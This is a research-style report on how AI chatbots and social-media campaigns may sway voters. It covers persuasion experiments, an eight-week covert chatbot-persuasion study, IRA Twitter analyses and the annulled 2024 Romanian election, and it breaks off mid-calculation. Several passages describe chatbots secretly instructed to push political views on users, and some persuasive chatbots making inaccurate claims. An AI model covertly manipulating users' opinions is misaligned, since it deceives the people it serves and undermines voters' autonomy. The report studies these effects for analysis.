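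The smaller American effect may reflect how much voters already knew about Trump. Opinions moved much further on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where 193 people without strong views ended up 22.7 points apart. But the experiments also differed in design. Some of the American conversations were about the candidates' personalities, while the Canadian and Polish ones focused on a policy issue important to the participant.

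Much of the chatbots' persuasive effect depended on their use of facts. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, the gap fell from 10.0 to about 4 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland. Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots promoting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate ones. The same difference in accuracy appeared when the researchers had twelve other models, including Chinese models and Musk's Grok, write opening messages for the American experiment, so it is unlikely to come from one owner's politics. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) suggests that it comes from imbalances in what the models "know".

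The accuracy scores call for some caution because the AI model that assigned them also marked down opinion. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's integrity, mainly for being subjective and biased. Still, its ratings of news articles agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and a politically balanced group of 801 Americans generally agreed with its ratings of the chatbots' statements.

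Lin and colleagues questioned the American participants again more than a month later and estimated that about a third of the initial shift in their opinions remained. This estimate is less reliable than the original result because it relates each person's later opinion to how far they had first moved, which the researchers did not randomly assign. Comparing the randomly assigned groups directly gave a similar figure, 26% of the original gap, but it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

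### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK, and also varied the models' instructions and training. Each participant discussed one of 707 political positions with a model for nine minutes on average. In the average condition, opinions moved 9.4 points on a 100-point scale compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation.

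| Change | Extra persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points | More accurate when later training was the same |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| Selecting replies by predicted effect, in open-weight models | 2.3 points | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | 16 points fewer accurate claims in the newer GPT-4o |
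| Information about the participant | 0.4 points | – |

Personal information had a surprisingly small effect, given how much public concern there has been about tailored propaganda. The number of factual claims mattered more, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The models seem to have become less accurate because they produced so many claims, not because falsehoods persuade better. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell but its persuasiveness did not change significantly.

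The most persuasive combination of these methods moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims it produced were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by using a second model to select its replies. They trained the second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. The system wrote at least 12 possible replies each time and sent the one with the highest prediction. A foreign campaign would therefore not need the largest model, but it would need thousands of conversations with measurements of people's opinions to train the second model.

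An influence campaign would also have to get voters to converse with its chatbot. In a British experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message. The British result is more convincing because the experiment was much larger, but the two studies also used different messages and topics.

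### AI against expert humans

A campaign could also pay people to talk to voters, so *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in text conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It was also compared with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. AI beat them by 4.6 points, although they had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

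AI's main advantage seems to be speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Participants were poor at spotting false claims. How strongly they felt that a partner had made things up barely correlated with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

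Most of the effect had faded among people questioned again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore gain much more from a conversation in the last week before an election than from one the previous year.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

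All these experiments put people into political conversations they might never have started themselves. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what a company could achieve by secretly changing a chatbot that people already use. They built a chatbot service running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. To get used to the service, participants first used it for at least four weeks for tasks such as planning trips.

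The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against the user's existing view of UBI. It was to do so in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. This was far more discreet than Grok's remarks about South Africa.
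- For 1,106 people, the chatbot had no such instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey.

The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had come across UBI. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested questions about money and the economy to everyone's home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen UBI mentioned at least once, though it came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

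| | Covert, eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion of UBI, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, yes or no | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.069, and it is statistically significant because the researchers had planned to test for movement in one direction only. On the yes-or-no question, the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no change in votes. The interval for the open conversation is well above zero, at 16.9 to 24.9 points.

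### Why the open conversation worked better

Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots are very persuasive once a persuasive conversation begins, but that such conversations are rare in ordinary use. Their data also allow a rough estimate of how much of the difference comes from people who never received the message. Among those who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, the effect on them was

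0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Among people who received an argument, the effect was twice as large as in the whole group, but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Failure to reach people therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold difference, leaving a factor of about five.

The most likely reason is that a passing remark persuades people much less than a conversation devoted to the subject. The sentences naming UBI totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. More remarks did not seem to increase the effect. The one-third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as the one-third whose conversations offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

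Timing may also exaggerate the difference. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening to mention UBI in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations, but these people were not a random group. The researchers cancelled a planned later survey, so they did not measure how long the open effect lasted. If it faded as in the 2025 British experiment, where around 40% remained after a month, it would have dropped to about 0.14, still four times the overall covert effect.

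Some participants noticed the covert persuasion. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not send significantly fewer messages, but they were being paid to use the chatbot, and ordinary customers could leave more easily. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased. However, people who had the open conversation about UBI recognised that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and still changed their views.

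### How far the covert result carries over

Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income (UBI) because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits into conversations about work and money. Both should make covert persuasion easier. Abortion appeared in 0.04% of conversations on their service and immigration in 0.3%, so a chatbot told to stay unnoticed would have had few chances to mention either. They expect even smaller effects in a prominent election. That seems right for a candidate like Trump but less certain for a newcomer in a smaller country, about whom voters may know as little as Americans do about UBI.

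Voters who ask for political information have already raised the subject, so a separate test by the same researchers is more relevant to them. Before the UBI experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They secretly instructed it to argue to some participants that social media is good for mental health, while it gave the others a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on UBI. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared after nine.

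So a hidden instruction can work fairly well when the user raises the subject. This test was not about a candidate, and the researchers had not registered it in advance, but it suggests that the 0.034 figure would underestimate the effect on someone who asks a slanted chatbot how to vote.

Such requests are rare. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, showing that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. Because people have many conversations, a small share of conversations can involve a larger share of people. On the researchers' own service, only 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms, but that was 1,501 conversations, or almost one for every two participants. The payments increased this number, and a few enthusiasts may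 account for much of it.

Velez and colleagues argue that people who raise politics with chatbots tend to be the most engaged and therefore the hardest to persuade. This may not apply to people who ask for a voting recommendation, since some of them are presumably undecided.

A determined company could also go further than the researchers, who changed only the system prompt and did not train the models to persuade or direct them to slanted sources. It could favour one side across many subjects, or leave inconvenient facts out of answers to questions that users ask anyway. The UBI experiment tested neither approach. But both would change many answers, which would make them easier for outsiders to detect.

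Even a small effect could be important when a chatbot has very many users, and Velez and colleagues accept that one as small as theirs could matter in a close election. But a large audience does not make the estimate more certain, and only a small share of users are undecided eligible voters in the target country. A large audience also includes more people who might notice and publicise a slant.

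The participants were American volunteers. The researchers invited almost five million voters, but only 4,423 enrolled, and Democrats were over-represented. The participants knew that they might encounter persuasive material, which could have made them more suspicious than ordinary users. But they had used the service for only a few weeks, and people may trust a chatbot more after relying on it for years.

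None of these experiments involved a foreign government or a company steering its own product. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between chatbots running on American and Chinese models, but the researchers wrote the instructions for both. The covert result is most relevant to an owner that already has users in the target country. A foreign campaign without control of a popular chatbot would have to start conversations itself, for example through fake accounts on a messaging app. The comparison with expert humans suggests that AI could be persuasive in that role, but the participants were paid, which gave them a reason to keep talking to a stranger about politics.

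## From exposure to votes: estimating the effect on an election

Experiments on feeds and chatbots measure how far opinions move among the people who take part. To estimate the effect on an election, one also needs to know how many voters a campaign reached and how many of them voted differently as a result. In a race between two candidates,

change in margin = 2 × share of voters reached × net share of those reached who switch

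The factor of two is there because a voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, which changes the margin by two votes. The net share is the share of voters who switch towards the campaign's candidate minus the share who switch away, perhaps because the campaign annoyed them.

Suppose a million people vote, a campaign reaches 20% of them, and a net 1% of those it reaches switch to its candidate. That is 2,000 people, so the margin changes by 4,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. If the campaign instead gets 2,000 of the opponent's supporters to stay at home, or brings out 2,000 extra supporters of its own candidate, the margin changes by only 2,000 votes, or about 0.2 points.

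| Scenario | Voters reached | Net switching | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20% | 1% | 0.40 points |
| Half the reach | 10% | 1% | 0.20 points |
| Persuasive conversations with a few voters | 3% | 5% | 0.30 points |
| A slight tilt in a feed that most voters use | 60% | 0.3% | 0.36 points |
| Fake accounts seen mainly by committed supporters | 5% | 0.1% | 0.01 points |

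Most of these inputs are invented, but the ones for conversations have some basis. About 3% of American adults had asked a chatbot for suggestions on how to choose a candidate in 2026, and 5% is roughly half the difference in intended votes between Canadians who talked to opposing chatbots. The scenario still assumes that all those conversations are slanted the same way and that the effect lasts until election day.

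### How close elections are

The same formula gives the net switching that a campaign reaching 20% of voters would have needed to cancel out the margin in some close contests.

| Contest | Margin | Net switching needed |
|---|---|---|
| US president, Florida, 2000 | 0.009 points | 0.02% |
| Moldova's referendum on EU membership, 2024 | 0.7 points | 1.8% |
| US president, Wisconsin, 2016 | 0.77 points | 1.9% |
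| Polish president, second round, 2025 | 1.8 points | 4.5% |

A change of 0.4 points would have reversed only the result in Florida, where 537 votes decided the presidency. Most national elections are not nearly this close.

In proportional systems, a small shift in votes usually moves a seat or two at most, unless a party is near the threshold for entering parliament. In Germany's 2025 election, the BSW fell fewer than 10,000 votes short of the 5% it needed. If it had won seats, the CDU/CSU and SPD together would not have had a majority.

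### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

View counts are a poor measure of the share of voters reached. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) had much better data for *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 campaign and collected the posts of every account those users followed. Twitter later identified the accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, so the researchers could count how many of the agency's posts had appeared in each user's timeline.

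Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the campaign's posts in the eight months before the election, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump. In the last month, the median user's timeline contained no Russian posts. The average user's contained about four a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

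The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, how polarised they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. They estimated that exposure reduced net switching from Hillary Clinton to Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a reduction of 1.15 points to an increase of 0.78.

Eady and colleagues compare this result with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. Taken at face value, the comparison is misleading in two ways. Their measure counts people who switched, and each of them changes the margin by two votes. On the other hand, only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else, the top of the interval implies a change in the national margin of

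2 × 0.21 × 0.78 ≈ 0.33 points

That is less than half of the Wisconsin margin, and Clinton would also have needed to win Michigan and Pennsylvania. The Russian posts therefore probably did not decide the election by persuading the Twitter users whose timelines they appeared in, unless their effect was much stronger in those three states.

This conclusion depends on exposure being unrelated to other reasons for changing one's vote. Nobody assigned the posts at random, and the interval reflects only sampling error. The researchers also could not tell which posts people read. For nearly all the attitudes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Their test could still have missed an effect the size of that from switching on X's algorithm in 2023, which moved opinions by 0.12 standard deviations. They did not study Russia's activity on Facebook or the hacking of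 Democrats' emails.

### Contact with Russian trolls in 2017

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, studied people who had contact with the agency's accounts, for example by liking a post or following someone who mentioned one. They combined surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats from October and November 2017 with non-public Twitter data. Contact had no significant effect on any of six outcomes, including feelings about the other party, political ideology and which political accounts people followed.

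The main weakness is that only 44 people in the main analysis had their first contact between the two surveys, so the researchers could have detected only a large effect. They also tracked ideology over a longer period, from 2016 to 2018, among 213 people who had had contact, and again detected no effect. But the surveys included no questions about voting and no independents, who may be easier to persuade. By then Twitter had also suspended many of the accounts, leaving about 100 active on a typical day instead of 300.

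Bail and colleagues suggest that the trolls mostly reached people who were already polarised. The best predictor of contact with them was how one-sided a person's network of political accounts was. Even among people who had such contact, it made up an average of only 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

### Later evidence on foreign campaigns

Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) reached a different conclusion in a later study, *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*. They found that the agency's troll accounts posted about 35% less on Russian public holidays, which have no obvious connection to American politics. In 2016 betting markets, the Democrats' odds of winning the presidency peaked on those days. The researchers consider this consistent with successful interference on Trump's behalf.

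This method could capture effects on people who never saw a Russian post. But it measures traders' expectations rather than votes, and it works only if a one-day pause in trolling changes those expectations almost immediately. The markets covered only about 14 of the holidays before the election, so coincidences could affect the result. In 2016, for example, two holidays fell on the days of the Nevada Republican caucuses and the Michigan primaries. The result is a reason to look for indirect effects, but it is weak evidence that the trolls changed votes.

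Random assignment provides firmer evidence about attitudes. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of TikTok and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Videos by influencers who praise China made people more favourable towards the country, while videos from Chinese state media made them less favourable. A campaign that hides its connection to a government may therefore do better than the government's own broadcaster, although the researchers did not establish that China had paid these influencers. They also found that such videos are relatively rare in real feeds. The experiment measured opinions of a foreign country straight after viewing, and these may be easier to change than a vote.

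### Why AI's effect may be smaller than feared

*Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay by Simon and Altay (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that most people have overestimated AI's effect on elections. AI makes misleading material cheaper and more realistic, but the supply online already exceeds demand. Voters have limited attention, most of them rely on a few sources they trust, and those who consume a lot of misinformation tend to seek it out. A perfect deepfake adds little because someone who wants to believe a story about a politician will often accept an old photo with a false caption.

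They also point out how little well-funded campaigns achieve. An analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. Another experiment showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and produced only small changes in turnout. Removing political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on whether they voted or how favourably they viewed the candidates.

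The 2024 elections seemed to confirm this. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI material made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms. These counts leave out undetected fakes, and they reflect the tools of two years ago. In 2025, the EU's diplomatic service found AI in 27% of the foreign incidents it examined.

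Simon and Altay add that if AI had swayed voters on a large scale, there would be signs such as unexplained gaps between polls and results. The absence of such signs is good evidence against a swing of ten points, but polls often miss by two or three points for ordinary reasons, so a change of 0.4 points would go unnoticed. Simon and Altay accept that the evidence rules out only strong effects.

### Close races, politicians and better models

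Critics can reply that a small effect is enough in a close race. This is true, but a campaign cannot know long in advance which races will be close. Suppose that, without the campaign, the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between a ten-point defeat and a ten-point victory. A shift of 0.4 points then changes the winner with a probability of

0.4 / 20 = 2%

That is a small risk for a single election. But a government or company that could produce such a shift in 50 similar elections would expect to change one result, and nobody could tell which one.

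Another objection is that the experiments miss effects that pass through politicians and the media. If a false story changes what candidates talk about, it also affects people in the control group, as in the feed experiments. Campaigns do pick up foreign material. Almond and colleagues cite a report that Donald Trump Jr., Eric Trump and Kellyanne Conway, then Trump's campaign manager, all posted material from a likely Russian troll account before the 2016 election. Simon and Altay answer that voters do not follow politicians blindly, especially against their own interests. That limits how far such a story can move opinion but does not show that the effect is zero. The ads also ran for only eight months, so they do not show what years of repetition would do.

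The objection that models have improved is stronger now than when the essay appeared. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments from early 2025 in which chatbots running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as campaign ads and a video of a teacher. By 2026, newer models were beating champion debaters. But better arguments increase the share of people who switch, not the share reached. Simon makes much the same point in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, noting that researchers had paid people to talk to the chatbots.

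Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs between $48 and $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. At those prices, the 2,000 switched votes in the example would cost roughly $100,000 to $150,000, which any government could afford. The real figure would probably be higher, because the researchers measured support for policies such as lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants, and policy views are easier to change than votes. They also found ordinary campaigning much easier to expand, since few people will start a conversation with a campaign's chatbot.

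AI agents might eventually solve that problem for campaigns. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of agents that coordinate and imitate how people behave online. If such accounts could win real followers, they would increase a campaign's reach as well as its persuasiveness. This is a forecast, however, and most AI-assisted campaigns that investigators have exposed so far failed to find much of an audience.

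The companies that own feeds and popular chatbots already have that audience. Simon and Altay cannot rule out that a company would manipulate its own system for political reasons, but they expect people to notice all but the subtlest attempts. The experiments on X and on covert chatbots give less reason for confidence. In the X experiment, most participants noticed no difference when researchers moved hostile posts in their feeds. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) also predicts that AI will rarely have a lasting effect on public opinion, but makes an exception for states that control AI development and can build their preferred narratives into the models.

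### Harm that does not depend on persuasion

Interference can damage an election without changing anyone's vote. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's 2016 campaign on social media may have had its largest effects by convincing Americans that it had worked. Doubts about Trump's legitimacy lasted for years, and the researchers think the resulting mistrust may have made Americans more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. When Romania annulled its 2024 presidential vote, it cancelled every ballot, whether or not the alleged interference had influenced the voter.

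Convincing fakes also give politicians an excuse to dismiss real evidence, a benefit that researchers call the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a photo of a large crowd. The crowd was real, as the Atlantic Council (2024) explained, and the claim was easy to refute because thousands of people had seen the crowd. The excuse would probably work better against a secret recording of a private meeting, where few witnesses could confirm what anyone said.

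Simon and Altay think that AI adds only a little to this problem, because politicians have always denied embarrassing facts and their supporters have often believed them. Limited experimental evidence suggests that the tactic can help a politician. In a small German experiment that they cite, people who had seen deepfakes rated all kinds of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them that the videos were fake.

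Warnings about AI may also reduce trust. In a survey about the 2024 US election, four out of five people were worried about AI's role in election misinformation, and those who followed more news about AI worried more. Worried people may choose to read more about the subject, so the survey doesn't show that the news caused the worry. Simon and Altay expect alarmist coverage to have a small effect on trust compared with other causes of its decline. Still, officials who expose a foreign campaign can give it a larger audience than it had before. They could reduce this risk by saying how many people had seen the material, if they know.

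### Why a single election cannot settle the question

Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording that suggested a pro-European candidate was rigging the vote went viral, and a party friendlier to Russia won. That party might have won anyway, because many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions or sympathised with Russia. Many commentators nevertheless called it the first election swung by a deepfake. Testing that claim would require holding the same election again without the recording.

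Researchers usually solve this problem with a control group, but no part of a country is fully isolated from a national campaign. People who never saw the recording may have heard about it from friends or on the news. An experiment during a real election would also raise ethical problems. Bail and colleagues say the most valid way to study Russian trolling might be to send similar messages to randomly chosen users, but that doing so would be highly unethical.

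As a result, few people have tried to measure AI's effects. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on how generative AI might harm the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure an impact, and all nine used one-off surveys or laboratory experiments. There is also no good baseline, because most earlier work on influence operations consists of separate case studies that were not designed to be comparable.

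Better data could narrow the uncertainty considerably. The most useful data would be platforms' records of how many different people in the target country saw a campaign's posts, and how often, including posts the platform later deleted. Eady and colleagues had to work with posts that people could have seen, but platforms know which posts actually appeared on people's screens.

Researchers could then link these records, with users' consent, to surveys before and after the vote. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment with American content creators in 2024 that used both self-reported votes and official voter files. The files record whether someone voted but not for whom, so they are most useful for measuring attempts to discourage voting. Because the ballot is secret, evidence on individual choices still has to come from surveys.

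With a simple comparison, those surveys would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in a candidate's support. Asking people in advance how they plan to vote can reduce that number a lot, but the main analysis of the 2017 trolls included 44 people, which is probably still too few.

Platforms could also randomise when they hide posts from a network of fake accounts. A company could hide them immediately in some randomly chosen districts and a few days later in others, and researchers could compare the official election results. This would leave some voters exposed for longer than necessary, so it would be hard to justify in the last days before an election. It would be more acceptable where a company cannot act everywhere at once and has to choose where to start.

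## The annulled Romanian presidential election of 2024

On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election, largely because of a campaign on TikTok. Two years later, there is good evidence that people manipulated the platform, but much less evidence about who directed them and almost none about how many votes they changed.

### From the first round to the rerun

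Călin Georgescu, a far-right, pro-Russian independent, entered the race in October 2024 and declared no campaign spending. He polled below 1% four weeks before the vote and at 10.6% on 20 and 21 November, according to *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference. On 24 November he came first with about 2.1 million votes, or 22.9%. Elena Lasconi, of the pro-European party USR, came second. The prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, missed the runoff by fewer than 3,000 votes.

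The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and validated the result on 2 December. Two days later, the president's office published declassified files from the intelligence services and the interior ministry, which described a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok and suggested that a foreign state was behind it. On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the runoff, the court unanimously annulled the election. It cited undeclared campaign funding and, as ChainCatcher reports, the "opaque use" of digital technology and AI. Albert (2024) points out in *TikTok and the Romanian elections* that the court applied Romanian electoral law, so its ruling did not settle whether TikTok had broken EU law.

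In March 2025, the electoral authorities rejected Georgescu's candidacy for the rerun, and the court upheld their decision. George Simion, who leads the far-right party AUR, came first on 4 May. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the runoff on 18 May.

### Coordinated accounts and comments

VIGINUM calls the method astroturfing, which means making a limited number of coordinated accounts look like a mass movement. According to Romanian intelligence, almost 25,000 pro-Georgescu accounts became very active in the two weeks before the first round. Of these, 797 had existed since 2016 but had done very little until 11 November. Each account used its own IP address, which made it hard for TikTok to see that they were linked.

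Real supporters also took part, and organisers directed them through Telegram and Discord channels, some set up as early as September 2022. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) traces how a network of Telegram channels helped Georgescu find an audience on TikTok. The organisers supplied ready-made clips and told volunteers to edit them before posting, because TikTok does not recommend copied videos in its main feed. They also gave volunteers hashtags and emoji to use and told them to praise Georgescu in comments under popular posts, especially those of other candidates.

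The aim was to make Călin Georgescu's name appear so often that TikTok's recommender system would treat him as a rising topic and show videos about him to people who had never looked for them. The hashtag #calingeorgescu received 73.2 million views in seven days, in a country with almost nine million TikTok users. His own account tripled its followers and views between 10 and 24 November.

These figures fit the theory, but they would also fit a candidate who had become popular for other reasons. Unlike X, TikTok does not publish its ranking weights, so outsiders cannot calculate how much exposure thousands of comments would produce. VIGINUM's report does not independently confirm the figure of 25,000 accounts, because the agency relied mainly on the declassified files, press investigations and TikTok's own statements.

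### Paid influencers and a party's money

More than 100 influencers, with over eight million followers between them, helped Georgescu without knowing it. They had accepted paid work through FameUp, a Romanian marketing platform. The interior ministry put the pay at about 390 lei (€78) for an influencer with 20,000 followers. Their script was to encourage people to vote and describe an ideal president without naming anyone. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with claims that Georgescu was that president. Most of the videos were not labelled as paid, which broke Romanian rules on election advertising and TikTok's own ban on political ads.

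FameUp named two organisations, Progresia and Fundament, as its clients, but VIGINUM could find no trace of either online. In December 2024, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax inspectors had traced the money to the National Liberal Party (PNL), which belonged to the governing coalition and had its own candidate for president. The party acknowledged paying an agency for a campaign but denied intending to help Georgescu. If the report is right, one of the best-known parts of the alleged foreign operation began as a domestic party's advertising, and Georgescu's promoters took it over in the comments. That would still be manipulation, but the payments to these influencers would not be evidence of Russian funding.

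Other influencers supported Georgescu openly. Between 24 October and 24 November, a Romanian businessman, Bogdan Peșchir, gave them at least $381,000 through TikTok's feature for sending gifts to creators. FA Agency, which presented itself as a South African firm, offered influencers €1,000 for a video. The French newspaper *Le Monde* found that it was a front for the Polish branch of a company that markets online casinos. VIGINUM found technical links between both firms and a Ukrainian advertising agency, but neither finding identifies FA Agency's client.

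### What TikTok found, and when

TikTok at first denied that anything unusual had happened. Romania Insider's *TikTok rejects Romania's allegation of preferential treatment given to far-right presidential candidate* reports that the company removed over 66,000 fake accounts and 10 million fake followers between September and November, but found no covert operation related to the election or external influence.

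In early December, TikTok announced that it had broken up a network of 78 accounts promoting Georgescu. Most of the network was in Romania, and it had 1,781 followers, which EDMO, a European network of disinformation researchers, considered small compared with the wider coordinated activity. TikTok also removed 12 accounts that favoured another candidate, Mircea Geoană, a former deputy head of NATO, according to Romania Insider's *TikTok reports on intense fraudulent activity related to elections in Romania*.

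The largest network, discovered later that month, had 27,217 accounts by TikTok's final count (VIGINUM, writing earlier, gives 27,199) and about 70,800 followers in total, according to VSquare. TikTok (2024) said the accounts used invented identities and posted comments about the elections but no videos. Someone had paid a seller of fake engagement to run them, and TikTok did not know who had directed the work or from where. Averaging about three followers each, the accounts could have reached voters only through comments under other people's videos.

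This network is easily confused with the 25,000 accounts in the intelligence files because the numbers are similar. According to the files, those accounts worked for Georgescu, whereas TikTok said that this network mainly promoted AUR and supported Georgescu "to a lesser extent". The two sets may overlap, but the published descriptions don't establish that they do.

The timing of the activity is also unclear. InfoRadar (2025), a publication of the Romanian defence ministry, stresses that TikTok removed the largest network only after the first round. But the removal date does not show when the accounts posted, and only comments posted before the vote could have influenced it. Some suspicious activity came too late to affect that round. Democracy Reporting International's *Manufactured Support* describes an account named after Georgescu that was created on 26 November, two days after the vote,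 and gained 15,000 followers almost immediately.

According to Albert, an experiment by the campaign group Global Witness found that TikTok's For You feed gave Georgescu much more prominence than Lasconi. Albert adds that nobody knows how much of the difference came from manipulation and how much from ordinary users' behaviour, a problem that also limits the audits of X and TikTok in Germany and the United States. The experiment compared the two candidates who had reached the runoff, so it probably shows the feed after the first round, when many Romanians wanted to find out who the surprise winner was. It is therefore weak evidence about what voters saw before 24 November.

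### Russia, AI and the result

| Claim | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts and hidden payments promoted Georgescu on TikTok | Established | TikTok's removals, and influencers who confirmed that they were paid |
| Russia directed the campaign | Alleged | Declassified files and officials' statements |
| The campaign depended on generative AI | Unknown | The court mentioned AI, but the methods described do not need it |
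| Manipulation put Georgescu into the runoff | Unknown | A late rise in the polls, with no measurement of the cause |

Many officials have blamed Russia. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of "serious indications" that foreign actors had interfered, according to OCCRP's *EU to Investigate TikTok Over Romania’s Cancelled Presidential Elections*. In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general accused Russia of a hybrid campaign. VIGINUM was more cautious, writing that the sponsor still had to be identified and that the Romanian authorities had only suggested that a foreign actor was involved.

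Russia had a motive, but the public evidence in Romania includes nothing like the undercover reporting and bank payments that exposed the Moldovan network. Russian direction therefore remains plausible but unproven.

The court's reference to AI is also hard to assess. The published files describe bots, volunteers and paid influencers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Romania Exposes TikTok Propaganda Campaign Supporting Pro-Russian Candidate*, the bots used identical hashtags and strings of emoji, which a simple script can do. TikTok's recommender system is itself a form of AI, so AI was involved as the target of the manipulation.

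The effect on the result would have had to be large to matter. Georgescu finished 3.8 percentage points ahead of Ciolacu in third place. For the manipulation to have put him into the runoff, it would have had to supply about

3.8 / 22.9 ≈ 17%

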